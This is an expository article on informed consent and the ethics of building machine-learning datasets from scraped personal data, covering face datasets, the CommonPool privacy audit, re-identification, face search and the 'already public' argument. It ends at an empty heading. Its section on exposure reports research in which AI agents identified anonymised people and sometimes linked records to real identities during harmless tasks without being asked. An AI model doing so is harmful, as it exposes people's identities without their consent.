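# Informed consent, benefits and harms in machine-learning datasets made from people's data

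## Informed consent and how datasets are made from people's data

A machine-learning dataset is a collection of examples, such as sentences, photographs or voice recordings, used to train a computer program to do a task or to test how well it does it. Many of these examples come from people, who wrote the sentence, took the photograph or appear in it. A person gives informed consent when they agree voluntarily, are able to decide, and understand what they are agreeing to after someone has explained it. The idea comes from medicine, where the researcher and the subject normally meet before the research begins. People who build datasets often use records of people they will never meet, so they have had to reconsider whether they need consent, and from whom.

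### What informed consent requires

Histories of informed consent usually begin with *The Nuremberg Code* of 1947, a set of ten rules for judging the physicians who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps. The first rule says that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The subject must have the legal capacity to consent, be free from force, fraud, deceit and duress, and know and understand enough to make an enlightened decision. The experimenter must therefore explain the experiment's nature, length, purpose, method and foreseeable hazards beforehand. Everyone who starts, directs or helps run the experiment is personally responsible for the quality of the consent and cannot delegate that duty. A later rule lets subjects end the experiment, but only if they reach a state in which continuing seems impossible to them.

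The best-known statement of the doctrine in the United States is the *Belmont Report*, written in April 1979 by a national commission that Congress had set up five years earlier. The commission cited past abuses, including the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left disadvantaged rural Black men with untreated syphilis long after an effective treatment had become generally available. It named three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to, which in practice leads to informed consent. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing possible benefits and minimizing possible harms, which leads to a systematic assessment of risks and benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets its benefits, and leads to the fair selection of subjects.

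Research ethics was therefore never only about consent. A harmless study can still wrong its subjects if nobody asked them, and consent doesn't justify exposing people to a risk that outweighs the value of the knowledge gained. The commission's remarks on justice are also relevant to the web. It warned against choosing groups of people as research subjects "simply because of their easy availability". It had in mind welfare patients, racial minorities and people in institutions. People who post holiday pictures are not usually dependent in that way, but dataset builders use their pictures in large part because they are easily available.

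The commission divided consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Writers on bioethics often list five elements, and *Informed Consent: Meaning and Elements*, an encyclopedia article, gives them as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consenting. The useful conditions for judging a dataset are disclosure, understanding, capacity, voluntariness and the freedom to withdraw.

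Disclosure covers the procedure, its purpose, its risks and expected benefits, and the right to ask questions and to leave at any time. It is harder to settle how much detail is enough. The commission rejected the medical custom of telling people what practitioners normally disclose, because research takes place where no common understanding exists yet. It suggested the standard of a "reasonable volunteer", who knows that the project is not necessary for their own care and needs enough information to decide whether they want to help produce knowledge.

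Many volunteers in drug trials do not understand, even after a plain explanation, that they may receive a placebo or that the trial exists to produce knowledge and may not benefit their own health, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Informed Consent*. A form that lists every serious risk can also be too long to follow. Philosophers disagree about whether poor understanding undermines consent. *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (Faden and Beauchamp, 1986) distinguishes autonomous authorization, which requires substantial understanding, from "effective" consent, which satisfies the rules of an institution or a legal system. On this view, a person can sign a valid form without autonomously authorizing anything. Critics reply that a researcher who has given someone a fair chance to understand has done enough. The dispute has limited practical importance in a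 clinic, where the doctor can explain again, but it matters much more for a website's terms of service, which every user had the chance to read.

Capacity is the ability to make the decision. Small children and some severely ill people lack it, so a parent or other representative must give permission, although the commission held that researchers should normally still respect these subjects' own objections. Voluntariness rules out coercion and undue influence. The commission defined coercion as an overt threat of harm to obtain compliance, while undue influence works through an excessive or improper offer. Its members admitted that nobody can state precisely where persuasion ends and undue influence begins. They held that a subject may leave at any time, without having to reach a threshold of distress like the one in the Nuremberg rules.

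Consent for one party to do one thing does not permit another party to do it, or the same party to do something else. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's formula, person A consents to B's doing something to A "under a certain description". In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), of the AI company Hugging Face, list what limits consent in medicine and data protection: a specific purpose, a clear scope, identifiable responsible parties, a time limit and a real way to withdraw. They point out that web scraping, the automated copying of material from websites, gives people no notice and so no chance to give or withdraw consent.

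### Three ways of getting data from people

Dataset builders can recruit participants as medical researchers do, by explaining the project and photographing or recording those who agree. In *About Face*, a survey of face datasets, Raji and Fried (2021) quote the report on a US government test of face recognition from 2000. The organisers told the unpaid volunteers beforehand what the pictures were for, and each volunteer expressly agreed to take part.

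Builders can also pay annotators, people who label, rate or write data for a dataset. This working relationship gives builders a natural opportunity to explain the dataset and ask for consent. But annotators can consent only for their own contributions, so if they label photographs of strangers, their consent doesn't cover the strangers.

Scraping involves no contact with the people whose data is collected, so they have no chance to agree or refuse unless the dataset's builder gives them one. Whether research rules count the people in scraped data as human subjects is a separate legal question.

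Many datasets combine these methods. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on datasets, describes how the field turned in the 2010s both to ever larger collections from the web and to crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through online marketplaces. A reader who is told that a dataset's contributors consented therefore needs to find out which contributors this refers to.

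### How face datasets moved from volunteers to scraped pictures

The move from recruiting people to scraping their images is best documented in face recognition. Raji and Fried surveyed 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019, containing 145,143,610 images of 17,733,157 people in total, and divided the history into four periods.

| Period | Datasets | Average images per dataset | Average people per dataset |
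|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 | 136 |
| 1996–2007 | 37 | 11,250 | 1,641 |
| 2007–2014 | 33 | 46,308 | 4,078 |
| After 2014 | 45 | 2,620,489 | 75,726 |

(The rows add up to 120 datasets, thirteen short of the survey's total.)

In the early years, researchers hired models and photographers, arranged the lighting and labelled the pictures by hand. The second period began in 1996 with the release of the Face Recognition Technology database (FERET). The US Department of Defense and the standards agency NIST funded FERET with $6.5 million, and it grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people, taken in 15 photography sessions over three years. Papers on datasets from these periods often mention the subjects' informed consent and who owned the pictures.

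Recognition programs of the time failed when the light changed, or when a person aged, changed expression or put on glasses, so researchers wanted more varied pictures than those taken in studios. In 2007 the dataset Labeled Faces in the Wild supplied them from the web. Harvey writes in *Origins and Endpoints* that it contained 13,233 images of 5,749 people, taken from Yahoo! News. Other researchers then collected faces from Google image search, YouTube and Flickr. In 2014 Facebook's researchers trained a model called DeepFace on four million profile pictures, and it came close to human accuracy. Datasets then grew from tens of thousands of images to millions.

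Consented photo shoots fell from 100% of data sources in the first period to 8.7% in the last, according to The Hustle, a business newsletter that reported on the survey. The other sources Raji and Fried list include web searches, mugshots, visa photographs, surveillance footage, older datasets and donated pictures.

A few very large collections dominate the survey's totals. One dataset, Celeb 500k, supplies 50 million of the images, about a third. NIST's continuing test of face-recognition systems supplies 14.4 million of the people, about four in five. NIST has drawn on official records such as visa photographs for its tests, so the total of 17.7 million is not a count of people whose pictures were scraped. Woodrow Bledsoe's first attempt at face recognition by computer, in 1964, used a book of mugshots rather than pictures of volunteers.

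The web gave builders a greater variety of people and conditions than photo shoots, at a much lower cost. In exchange, as Raji and Fried put it, they lost control. They could no longer obtain subjects' consent, record who was in the data or keep the quality even. The clearest case is children. Builders extending Labeled Faces in the Wild to add young faces searched Google Images for words such as "baby", "kid" and "teenager". The survey found that datasets of this kind rarely involve even a parent's consent.

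### From a web page to a trained model

A scraped dataset typically goes through crawling, extraction, filtering, annotation and release before a developer uses it in training. For text, the crawling is often done by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies a large sample of the web and gives the copies away. Its crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it finds, ran from 7 to 20 August 2026. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) reports that it collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). The October crawl collected 2.16 billion pages, by Common Crawl's figures. Extraction then removes each page's code and keeps the words. When compressed, the August pages take up 84.78 tebibytes (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes) and their plain text takes up 5.84 tebibytes.

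The dataset curator is the person or group that selects, filters and assembles the data and decides how to release it. Scheuerman, Weathington and colleagues (2023), in *From Human to Data to Dataset*, describe how the curators of MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset, started from an existing collection of Flickr pictures. Their filter favoured people whom a program could learn to recognise. They used a face detector to remove images without faces, and dropped accounts that had posted only a few pictures to improve the chance of having several of the same person.

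Annotation, the labelling of collected data, involves interpretation, as Paullada and colleagues stress. For ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs for object recognition, crowdworkers mostly indicated whether a given object was visible in a picture, and each picture received a single label even if it showed several things. When other researchers rebuilt ImageNet by the documented method, changing how much annotators had to agree produced very different datasets. Annotation also affects data subjects, the people the records are about, because it can attach previously unpublished statements to them. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, each picture has forty labels, which include "chubby", "double chin" and "attractive". A person who was content to have a picture online may well object to such labels.

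Once a curator releases a dataset, copies spread. Scheuerman and colleagues examined 125 computer-vision datasets from public sources and found that anyone could download 75 of them without an access agreement, which leaves no record of who holds the data. Curators also build new datasets from old ones. The face dataset DiveFace came from MegaFace, for example, and 22 of the 125 datasets drew on earlier ones. Even retracting a dataset therefore does not remove its pictures from these copies and newer datasets.

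In training, a developer runs a program over the examples and adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. The developer has often had no dealings with anyone earlier in the chain. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, a trade-press account of a November 2025 investigation by The Atlantic, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the companies that train on Common Crawl's archive. A journalist whose article is in that archive dealt with a newspaper, and the crawler run by Common Crawl, a nonprofit, visited the newspaper's website. The Nuremberg rule that nobody may delegate the duty to check consent is hard to apply to such a chain, since each organisation can assume that an earlier one asked.

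### Whose permission covers one photograph

Scheuerman and colleagues imagine an events photographer, Jordan, who uploads pictures of weddings, birthday parties and concerts to Flickr. Researchers scrape the pictures into datasets for face detection, gender classification and beauty rating, and neither Jordan nor the people pictured know about it. If the bride, rather than Jordan, uploaded a wedding picture, a photograph of one guest would involve four parties: the guest, Jordan who took it, the bride who uploaded it, and the researchers who scraped it.

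The guest is the data subject, who agreed at most to being in a wedding picture. Jordan, the photographer, is normally the rights holder, who owns the copyright and can license others to copy the picture. The bride is the uploader. She accepted the website's terms when she posted the picture, but her acceptance binds neither Jordan nor the guest. The website's operator controls access to the pages. If the operator lets a curator copy the picture, the curator still lacks Jordan's licence. If Jordan grants one, the curator still lacks the guest's consent to face recognition.

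Scheuerman and colleagues examined 125 datasets and found that the makers of only two mentioned consent when describing how they collected the data. The makers of FACEBOOK100 had permission from 50 people, but it is unclear whether those people's friends, who are also in the data, had agreed. The makers of Flickr1024 had permission from the copyright holders. For a further dataset, TLL, permission came from the website's administrators, not from the copyright holders or the people pictured. Makers who didn't mention consent may still have asked for it, but those who took their pictures from a search engine would have had great trouble finding the people to ask.

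*The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015) describes a dataset of one million photographs of 690,572 people. All came from Flickr pictures under Creative Commons licences, standard licences by which copyright owners let others reuse their work. Companies had far larger collections of faces, but privacy constraints kept them from being made public. The openly licensed pictures had no such constraint, but their licences recorded only the photographer's permission, not that of anyone else in the picture.

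## Finding out who is in the data and how they could be harmed

The licences on a set of Flickr photographs show who took them, but somebody has to look at the pictures to find out who appears in them. Nobody can look at every picture in the largest datasets. At one picture a second without a break, a person would need about 400 years to get through 12.8 billion. Curators and outside researchers therefore audit a dataset by searching part of it for particular kinds of content and estimating how much of it the rest contains. Once they know what kinds of people and information are there, they can work out who might be harmed and how.

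### Auditing a collection too large to read

In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024) organise an audit around three questions: who is in the data, what content is in it, and how the two are associated. They advise starting with general questions, such as whether the data shows people at all and how much of it is sensitive, then moving to narrower ones, such as how often a particular group appears alongside violent or sexual content. Testing every combination of group and content would produce more results than anyone could use.

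Random sampling works well for the general questions. If 2,500 pictures in a random sample of 10,000 contain a face, then about a quarter of the pictures in the whole collection do, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point.

Sampling works much less well for rare items. Suppose a curator checks 10,000 random items from a collection of 12.8 billion and finds no passports. If passports make up a share p of the collection, the chance of finding none in the sample is (1 − p)^10000, which is 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. (For any large sample, dividing 3 by the sample size gives this value of p, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three.) The curator can therefore be 95% confident only that passports make up less than 0.03% of the collection, or fewer than 3.84 million items. To bring that limit down to 1,000 passports, the curator would have to check 38.4 million items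 and find none.

Auditors use detectors, programs that flag items likely to contain what the auditor is looking for. Some match patterns, such as the nine digits of a US Social Security number, and others recognise names or faces. To search for words inside an image, auditors first run text recognition, which turns them into text that a detector can read. Auditors judge a detector by its precision, the share of flagged items that are real cases, and its recall, the share of real cases that it flags.

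To measure recall, someone must already have found the real cases by hand. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, describe a dataset where this has been done. It contains 400,000 scanned pages from the files of US tobacco companies, which became public through lawsuits, and researchers use it to test programs that sort documents by type. A team of nine annotated the pages for personal information and found sensitive data on 15,956 of them (4.0%), including 2,342 Social Security numbers and 12,800 dates of birth. One expert read about half of the pages alone, so even this count may be slightly low.

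Larson and Leach then ran four widely used detectors on 1,773 of the annotated documents. Microsoft's Presidio found 97% of the documents with a Social Security number and Google's tool found 93%, but Amazon's found 77% and Microsoft's Azure service only 70%. Larson and Leach had recorded eleven kinds of sensitive information, seven of which none of the tools could detect. The tools that detected addresses could not distinguish a home address from an office address.

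People also need to check a detector's output, including some of the items it did not flag. In *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs* (2025), which concerns training language models on sensitive text, annotators review a 1% sample of sentences, half flagged and half unflagged. An auditor who read only flagged sentences would find false alarms but no misses. The rule of three applies here too, so an auditor who reads 1,000 unflagged items without finding a miss still can't rule out misses in up to 0.3% of all unflagged items.

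The last step is to scale the result up to the whole collection. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 items in a random 0.1% sample, human reviewers confirm 700 of them, and earlier tests put the detector's recall at 70%. The sample then contains about 1,000 real cases, and the whole collection about a million. Without a recall estimate, the auditor can only report 700,000 as a rough minimum, with a range for sampling error.

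Auditors can find more problems by looking where problems are likely. In an earlier sample of the résumés in RVL-CDIP's test set, the same researchers found a date of birth on 43.6% and a Social Security number on 7.7%. But if an auditor reads extra résumés, the rate of problems they find can't be applied to the whole dataset, because the sample isn't random. Díaz and colleagues add that any count based on a program's guesses, such as guesses of people's apparent age, inherits that program's biases. Most of the available tools also work best on English and Western material, so an audit can easily overlook people elsewhere.

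### The audit of DataComp CommonPool

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) used all of these steps to audit DataComp CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion images with captions. Its curators released it in April 2023 for research on models that connect images with words. They took the image links and captions from Common Crawl's copies of the web from 2014 to 2022, and published the links instead of the images, so each user has to download the images separately. By the time the audit appeared, users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times. The curators had filtered out sexual and toxic material and supplied a download program that blurs faces. They also warned in their documentation that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data.

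In April 2025 the auditors downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million items, though 21.4% of the image links no longer worked. They ran text recognition on the images, then searched the captions and the recognised text with Presidio and with keywords. Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for identity or account numbers, so the auditors counted only what they had confirmed by eye.

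| What the auditors looked for | Sample | Flagged by software | Confirmed by people | Estimate for all 12.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | 12.8 million | No total given | Examples of several kinds | None |
| Résumés of people with a public online presence | 12.8 million | 3,770 | 168 | 136,000–200,000 |
| Images with faces that the blurring tool missed | 100,000 | 1,445 | 854 | 100–119 million |

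The identity documents included passports, driver's licences, birth certificates and Social Security numbers. The auditors also found credit cards with the holder's full name and the security code. They traced one Social Security number, on a military document, to a social media account under the same name. CommonPool's copy of the document came from a different website, so the owner could have deleted the original post without affecting that copy.

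The keyword search for résumés and cover letters found 3,770 items, of which 3,634 were still available. The auditors removed illegible and obviously fake ones, which left 805. They then searched for each person online and kept a document only if it shared at least three details, such as a job title and a university, with a LinkedIn profile or similar page. That left 168. Multiplying by 1,000 gives an estimate of 168,000 for the full dataset, and the commonly quoted "at least 136,000" is the lower end of the range for sampling error. The figure is a count of images, not people, and some documents appeared on several sites. It also excludes documents that the keywords missed or whose owners had private profiles.

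Most of the 168 résumés included contact details. Some gave the person's religion, disability or criminal record, and some included other people's information, such as a referee's phone number or a child's date of birth.

To test the blurring, the auditors ran a second face detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where CommonPool's own detector had found none. The auditors checked all of these and confirmed real human faces in 854, while most of the others were drawings. Scaled up to the whole dataset, that is about 109 million images. This is a minimum, because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed and pictures in which CommonPool's detector caught one face but not another. Most of the missed faces were tiny, under 400 square pixels, and hard to recognise on their own, but 52 of the 854 images came with a name and 48 showed a young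 child.

### What blurring and filtering can do

CommonPool's blurring tool hides most faces. It marked at least one face in about 25,000 of the 100,000 images, far more than the 854 where it failed completely. In the curators' tests, models trained on blurred images also did about as well as models trained on the originals. Curators therefore have good reason to use such a tool, but because it misses some faces, they can't justify calling the result anonymous.

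CommonPool is so large that a filter that fails on 0.1% of items would still leave 12.8 million failures. Filters also tend to handle only one kind of information. A person whose face is blurred can still be identified if the caption names them, and CommonPool's curators did not search captions for names, email addresses or identity numbers. Users can also turn the blurring off. The download program needs a list of where each face is to blur it, and because that list is published, it would help anyone who wanted to cut out the faces and collect them. The blurring tool also does not protect everyone equally, since the faces it missed were in darker pictures and, by Rekognition's estimates, were younger on average.

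Larson and Leach protected RVL-CDIP more thoroughly. They replaced each sensitive detail with an invented one of the same kind, printed in a matching typeface. If they had missed a real Social Security number, a reader could no longer tell it from the fakes. A document-sorting program gave the same answers on all 445 résumés they tested before and after the change, so they saw no research reason to keep distributing the originals. They could do this only because people had already located 39,435 sensitive passages by hand. Nobody can do that for billions of items, and software is not yet a full substitute. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), which presents a new detector of personal information, warns that the detector can miss identifiers and should not be relied on alone.

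### Exposure and re-identification

The most direct harm is that a stranger reads something private. According to Larson and Leach, a page with someone's name, date and place of birth, home address and Social Security number contains most of what an identity thief needs. They infer this risk from the pages' contents, not from known frauds. The employees in RVL-CDIP gave these details to a personnel office decades ago, and neither they nor their employers could have foreseen that the papers would become part of a machine-learning dataset.

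Curators sometimes reply that scraped information was already public, so the dataset adds nothing. Privacy scholars answer that people have some protection when information about them is scattered over millions of pages, because it is hard to find. Hong and colleagues argue that collecting it in one place removes that protection. Collecting it also creates copies that those people can't delete.

Removing names from a dataset protects people less than it used to, because AI agents can now work out who someone is from the remaining details. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. These users had linked their profiles to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, usernames and other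 direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web access to identify the person. The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and declined to name almost all of the others. Of the names it gave, 90% were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

The risk of being identified is probably lower than 67% for an ordinary user of an anonymous forum. People who link to their LinkedIn page aren't trying to hide and may reveal more in their posts, and the researchers call their profiles much easier to identify than most. They also couldn't rule out that the models had seen some of the posts in training. In a smaller test, they used interviews with scientists that the AI company Anthropic had published with identifying details removed. The agent appeared to identify 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, but the researchers had to judge the matches themselves.

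In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended this test to all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, most of them with people who weren't scientists, and verified 43 matches (3.4%). They also wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. The best models identified about 48% of these people. When Wen and Li masked names in a sample of the interviews whose subjects models had identified, at least one model still identified the person in 85.3% of them.

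The gap between 3.4% and 48% suggests that the risk depends heavily on how much else about a person is online. Even 3.4% of a million contributors is 34,000 people. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes linked records to real people while doing harmless tasks, without being asked to identify anyone. Lermen and colleagues suggest that before releasing a dataset, researchers test whether an agent can identify people in it, because they can't take the data back afterwards.

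### Models that reproduce their training data

A person's data can also reach strangers through a model, because training sometimes fits a model so closely to its examples that it can reproduce one of them. Hong and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which researchers recovered more than a thousand training images from image generators, and personal information from ChatGPT. Some of the generated images were almost identical to the originals.

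In Wen and Li's more recent tests with the artificial interviews, three models that anyone can download still identified 15–28% of the people with web search turned off, using only the interview and what they had learned in training. Cutting off a model's web access therefore does not prevent it from identifying people, although the people in these tests had put a good deal about themselves online. This ability is different from copying a document word for word.

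Personal information in a dataset won't necessarily appear in a model's output, and most training examples may never do so. However, a curator can't tell in advance which examples will. Hong and colleagues also cite research suggesting that removing some personal information may lead a model to memorise what is left.

### Face search and surveillance

A collection of photographs becomes a surveillance tool when someone makes it searchable by face. A program converts each face into a list of numbers, does the same for a new picture of an unknown person, and returns the closest matches. The US company Clearview AI built such a service from photographs it scraped from social media. Regulators in several countries have ruled its scraping unlawful.

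Clearview is still contesting those rulings. A UK fine of £7.5 million came before the Court of Appeal on 19–21 October 2026, according to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026). The company argued that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). In the United States, a federal appeals court threw out the company's settlement with people whose photographs it had used, and they are still waiting for a remedy years after the scraping. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* (2026) explains that a representative of the nationwide group should first have agreed to a deal with such "meager" benefits.

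Facial recognition searches are becoming more revealing. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes a tool that could match a face and then automatically research the person's background and associates. If someone posted a wedding guest's picture online, a search starting from that picture could produce a file on the other guests too.

A wrong match can do serious damage. Alain Vizcay Osorio went to jail in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud after a face-recognition match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky allowed his lawsuit against the detective to go ahead. Police forces use several systems, and some search only official photographs, so the case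 is not evidence about Clearview in particular. But a search can only return people who are in the collection, so a curator who adds someone's picture exposes that person to some risk of a false match.

### Sexual and fraudulent imitation

Image and voice generators learn how faces look and voices sound from pictures and recordings of a great many people. A user can then adapt a generator to one person with a few pictures or recordings, and make a fake sexual image or a fraudulent phone call. The people in the original dataset helped make this possible, but the victim may never have been in it. Removing one person's pictures from the dataset therefore gives that person little protection against fakes.

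The link is more direct when the dataset itself contains the abusive material. Díaz and colleagues report that earlier audits of image datasets found sexual pictures published without the subjects' consent, and in 2023 an investigator found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a predecessor of CommonPool.

Fraud often requires only text. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI agents gathered public information about people and compiled comprehensive profiles of 88% of them. The agents then wrote personalised scam emails, and recipients clicked on the links about as often as on those in emails by human experts. The experiment shows how useful the contents of a résumé would be to criminals, since an employer's name and a referee's phone number make a false message more believable. It doesn't show that criminals use training datasets, because the agents searched the open web.

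### Stereotyping and harm to groups

Some harms come from patterns across many records, so checking each record for private details won't reveal them. If a dataset mostly shows one group of people alongside crime or sexual content, a model may learn the association and repeat it. Díaz and colleagues collect older findings of this kind. For example, models trained mainly on news text showed biases against certain countries and professions, and image classifiers trained mostly on Western pictures made more mistakes on pictures from elsewhere.

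CommonPool's curators found that models trained on images with blurred faces could still guess race and gender much better than chance, perhaps from clothing and surroundings or from faces the blurring tool had missed. Filtering out pages that contain words a minority uses about itself can reduce offensive content but leave the group almost unrepresented in the data. An audit should therefore examine what a filter removed as well as what it kept.

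Group harm can also reach people who stayed out of the dataset. Hong and colleagues distinguish the data subject from the model subject, the person about whom a trained model makes a decision. A job applicant who never posted a résumé may face a screening program trained on thousands of other people's résumés. If enough members of a religious or sexual minority write openly online, a model could learn to guess who else belongs to it. Those who wrote may have agreed to the use of their posts, but they could not agree on behalf of the others. Lermen and colleagues warn, without documenting cases, that governments could use re-identification against dissidents and journalists, for whom the consequences would be far worse than for most people.

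### Being used without being asked

Finally, some people object to the use of data without permission even when no harm follows. They think people have a claim to decide what others do with their likeness and their words, and that a researcher who ignores this claim wrongs them even if they never find out. Suppose a researcher trains a model on someone's holiday photographs without asking, the model never reproduces them, and nobody ever identifies the person. On this view, the researcher has still wronged that person, much as a neighbour who borrows a car without permission wrongs its owner even if the car comes back clean and full of petrol. Someone who judges actions only by their effects on people's lives would see nothing wrong with the researcher's use of the photographs.

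A high school student gave an interview for a news article about a queer event and sent in a photograph. The student's name and picture are now in the CommonPool dataset, though the student probably agreed only to appear in the article.

There is some evidence that people care about how their data is used. Scheuerman and colleagues cite interviews with photographers who were displeased to learn that IBM had used their Flickr pictures in a face-recognition dataset without their consent. The people in the pictures might feel differently. Other research they review found that most people don't know that researchers use their online data, and that their reactions depend on the kind of data, the purpose and who is collecting it. So a curator can't assume that everyone would object, or that nobody would. Most of the people concerned can't tell the curator what they want, because they can't find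 out which datasets they are in.

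## Deciding whether public posts and pictures may be used without consent

Most people whose posts and pictures are in a dataset can't tell its curator what they want, so the curator has to decide whether using the material without asking is right, which is a separate question from whether it is legal. Defenders of this practice usually argue that the material is already public, that people who post it have implicitly given permission, that a model learns the way a person does, that no single contribution matters, or that asking everyone is impossible.

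Each of these arguments has to address both a creator's claim over a work and a data subject's claim over information about them. A novelist can object to a company training a model on their novel even if the book contains nothing about their life. A patient can object to finding their medical file in a dataset although a hospital wrote it. Someone who blogs about their own illness has both claims and, as with the wedding photograph, satisfying one may not satisfy the other.

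### The argument that the material is already public

One argument is that dataset curators don't need permission to use public posts and pictures because anyone can already see them. On this view, copying them reveals nothing new about the people in them, and a use that reveals nothing new does those people no wrong.

Sociologists at Harvard and the University of California, Los Angeles relied on this argument in 2008. They had downloaded the Facebook profiles of a whole class of first-year students at one American college, with permission from Facebook and the college but without asking the students. *But the data is already public* (Zimmer, 2010) describes the case. Of the 1,640 students, 97.4% had a profile. The researchers recorded their gender, ethnicity, home state, political views, friendships and cultural tastes, and added the college's housing records. They took privacy seriously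 by the standards of the time. They removed names, got approval from an ethics committee, delayed releasing the data on cultural tastes, and made other researchers sign terms that forbade re-identification.

The researchers released the first part of the dataset on 25 September 2008 and described its source as an anonymous university in the northeastern United States. Within days Zimmer had worked out that it was Harvard, without opening the data. The codebook, a public list of what the dataset contained, gave the size of the class and a list of majors that only Harvard offered. It also showed that the class had one Albanian, two Armenians and three Bulgarians. A reader who knew which student was the Albanian could have looked up that student's politics and friends in the data. Zimmer didn't try to identify any students, so the case doesn't show how many he could have found.

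The project's leader, Jason Kaufman, replied that the dataset contained almost nothing that wasn't on Facebook, where a hacker could get it just as easily. That was doubtful, because the team apparently used Harvard students as research assistants. According to *Harvard's Privacy Meltdown*, a news article on the case, these assistants could see profiles that their owners may have shown only to other people at Harvard. Students could also edit or delete their profiles, but not the researchers' copy, which the team planned to add to each year until graduation. The team suspended access within two weeks of the release, and the data was still offline a year later.

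Part of the difficulty is that "public" can mean different things. A holiday picture with forty views, for example, is public only in the sense that a stranger could open it. In *The Great Scrape*, a law review article on web scraping and privacy, Solove and Hartzog (2025) distinguish three meanings. The word can describe how many people have seen something, or could be expected to. It can be a label that an authority attaches, as when a legislature opens court records to everyone. Or it can mean "not private", but an argument that relies on this meaning is circular, because the dispute is about whether people have a privacy interest in the material.

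Privacy scholars say that information has practical obscurity when it is public but hard to find. People rely on this when they talk on buses or take out the rubbish in their pyjamas, because the few who notice will soon forget. In 1989 the US Supreme Court recognised a privacy interest in such obscurity when it upheld a refusal to give reporters the criminal histories that the FBI had compiled on individuals. The reporters argued that the underlying records were public, but the court held that records scattered among courthouses and police stations differ greatly from a computerised summary kept in one place. Xiao argues similarly in *Bad Bots* that social media users keep a privacy interest in what they have posted because they post in an environment of obscurity and trust.

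The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has argued that scraping shouldn't be treated as special, because a scraper is an automated browser that records what a human visitor could write down by hand. Solove and Hartzog reply that scale changes the nature of scraping. Clearview AI scraped more than three billion images for its face search, which nobody could have built by hand. Copying one picture makes the people in it no easier to find, but they become easier to find once someone has copied billions and indexed them by face.

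The public-data argument still works for material that its subjects wanted everyone to know, such as a minister's speech on tax policy, because it was never obscure. The argument does little to answer creators such as illustrators, who want as many people as possible to see their work but object to how it is used. The designer Mantia (2024) writes in *Training AI* that free access to the public web does not make its contents free to use.

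### Contextual integrity

Obscurity explains why collecting scattered information matters, but not why sharing information with only a few people can be wrong. The philosopher Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, proposed a broader test. Every social setting has norms about what information is appropriate there and how it may be shared. Privacy is intact when information flows by these norms and violated when it doesn't, even if the information was never secret. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* describes this as perhaps the dominant theory of privacy among policy-minded scholars of law and computer science.

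*Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), on Zimmer's website, gives the example of a physician who consults a colleague. She may share the patient's symptoms and family history, because they help with the diagnosis, but not the patient's name. The patient need not have agreed to each conversation. Contextual integrity therefore doesn't require consent for every use. Consent matters when the norms of the setting call for it, or when someone wants to do something those norms don't cover.

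Nissenbaum (2007) lists the theory's elements as contexts, informational norms, appropriateness, roles and principles of transmission (the terms on which information passes from one party to another). To apply them, a curator can describe the flow of information before and after collection: whom it is about, who sends and receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it moves. In the Facebook case, the students and most of the facts stayed the same. The recipients changed from friends and classmates to any researcher whose application the team approved, and the terms changed from a page the student controlled to a permanent copy with housing records attached. Because of these changes, the fact that the information was already on Facebook did not make the new use appropriate.

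The test is harder to apply where norms are unsettled. People have had centuries to work out what doctors may repeat, but only a few years to form expectations about AI training. The theory also seems to favour whatever people are used to. If companies scrape for long enough, people may come to expect it, and scraping would then become the norm it once breached. Defenders of the theory can answer that established norms are only presumed to be right. A new practice can replace an old one if it serves the purposes of the setting better, and familiarity alone doesn't justify a practice that defeats those purposes. A curator would then ask, for example, whether patients on a health forum would still write frankly to one another if they knew that companies were copying the forum.

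### The argument that posting implies permission

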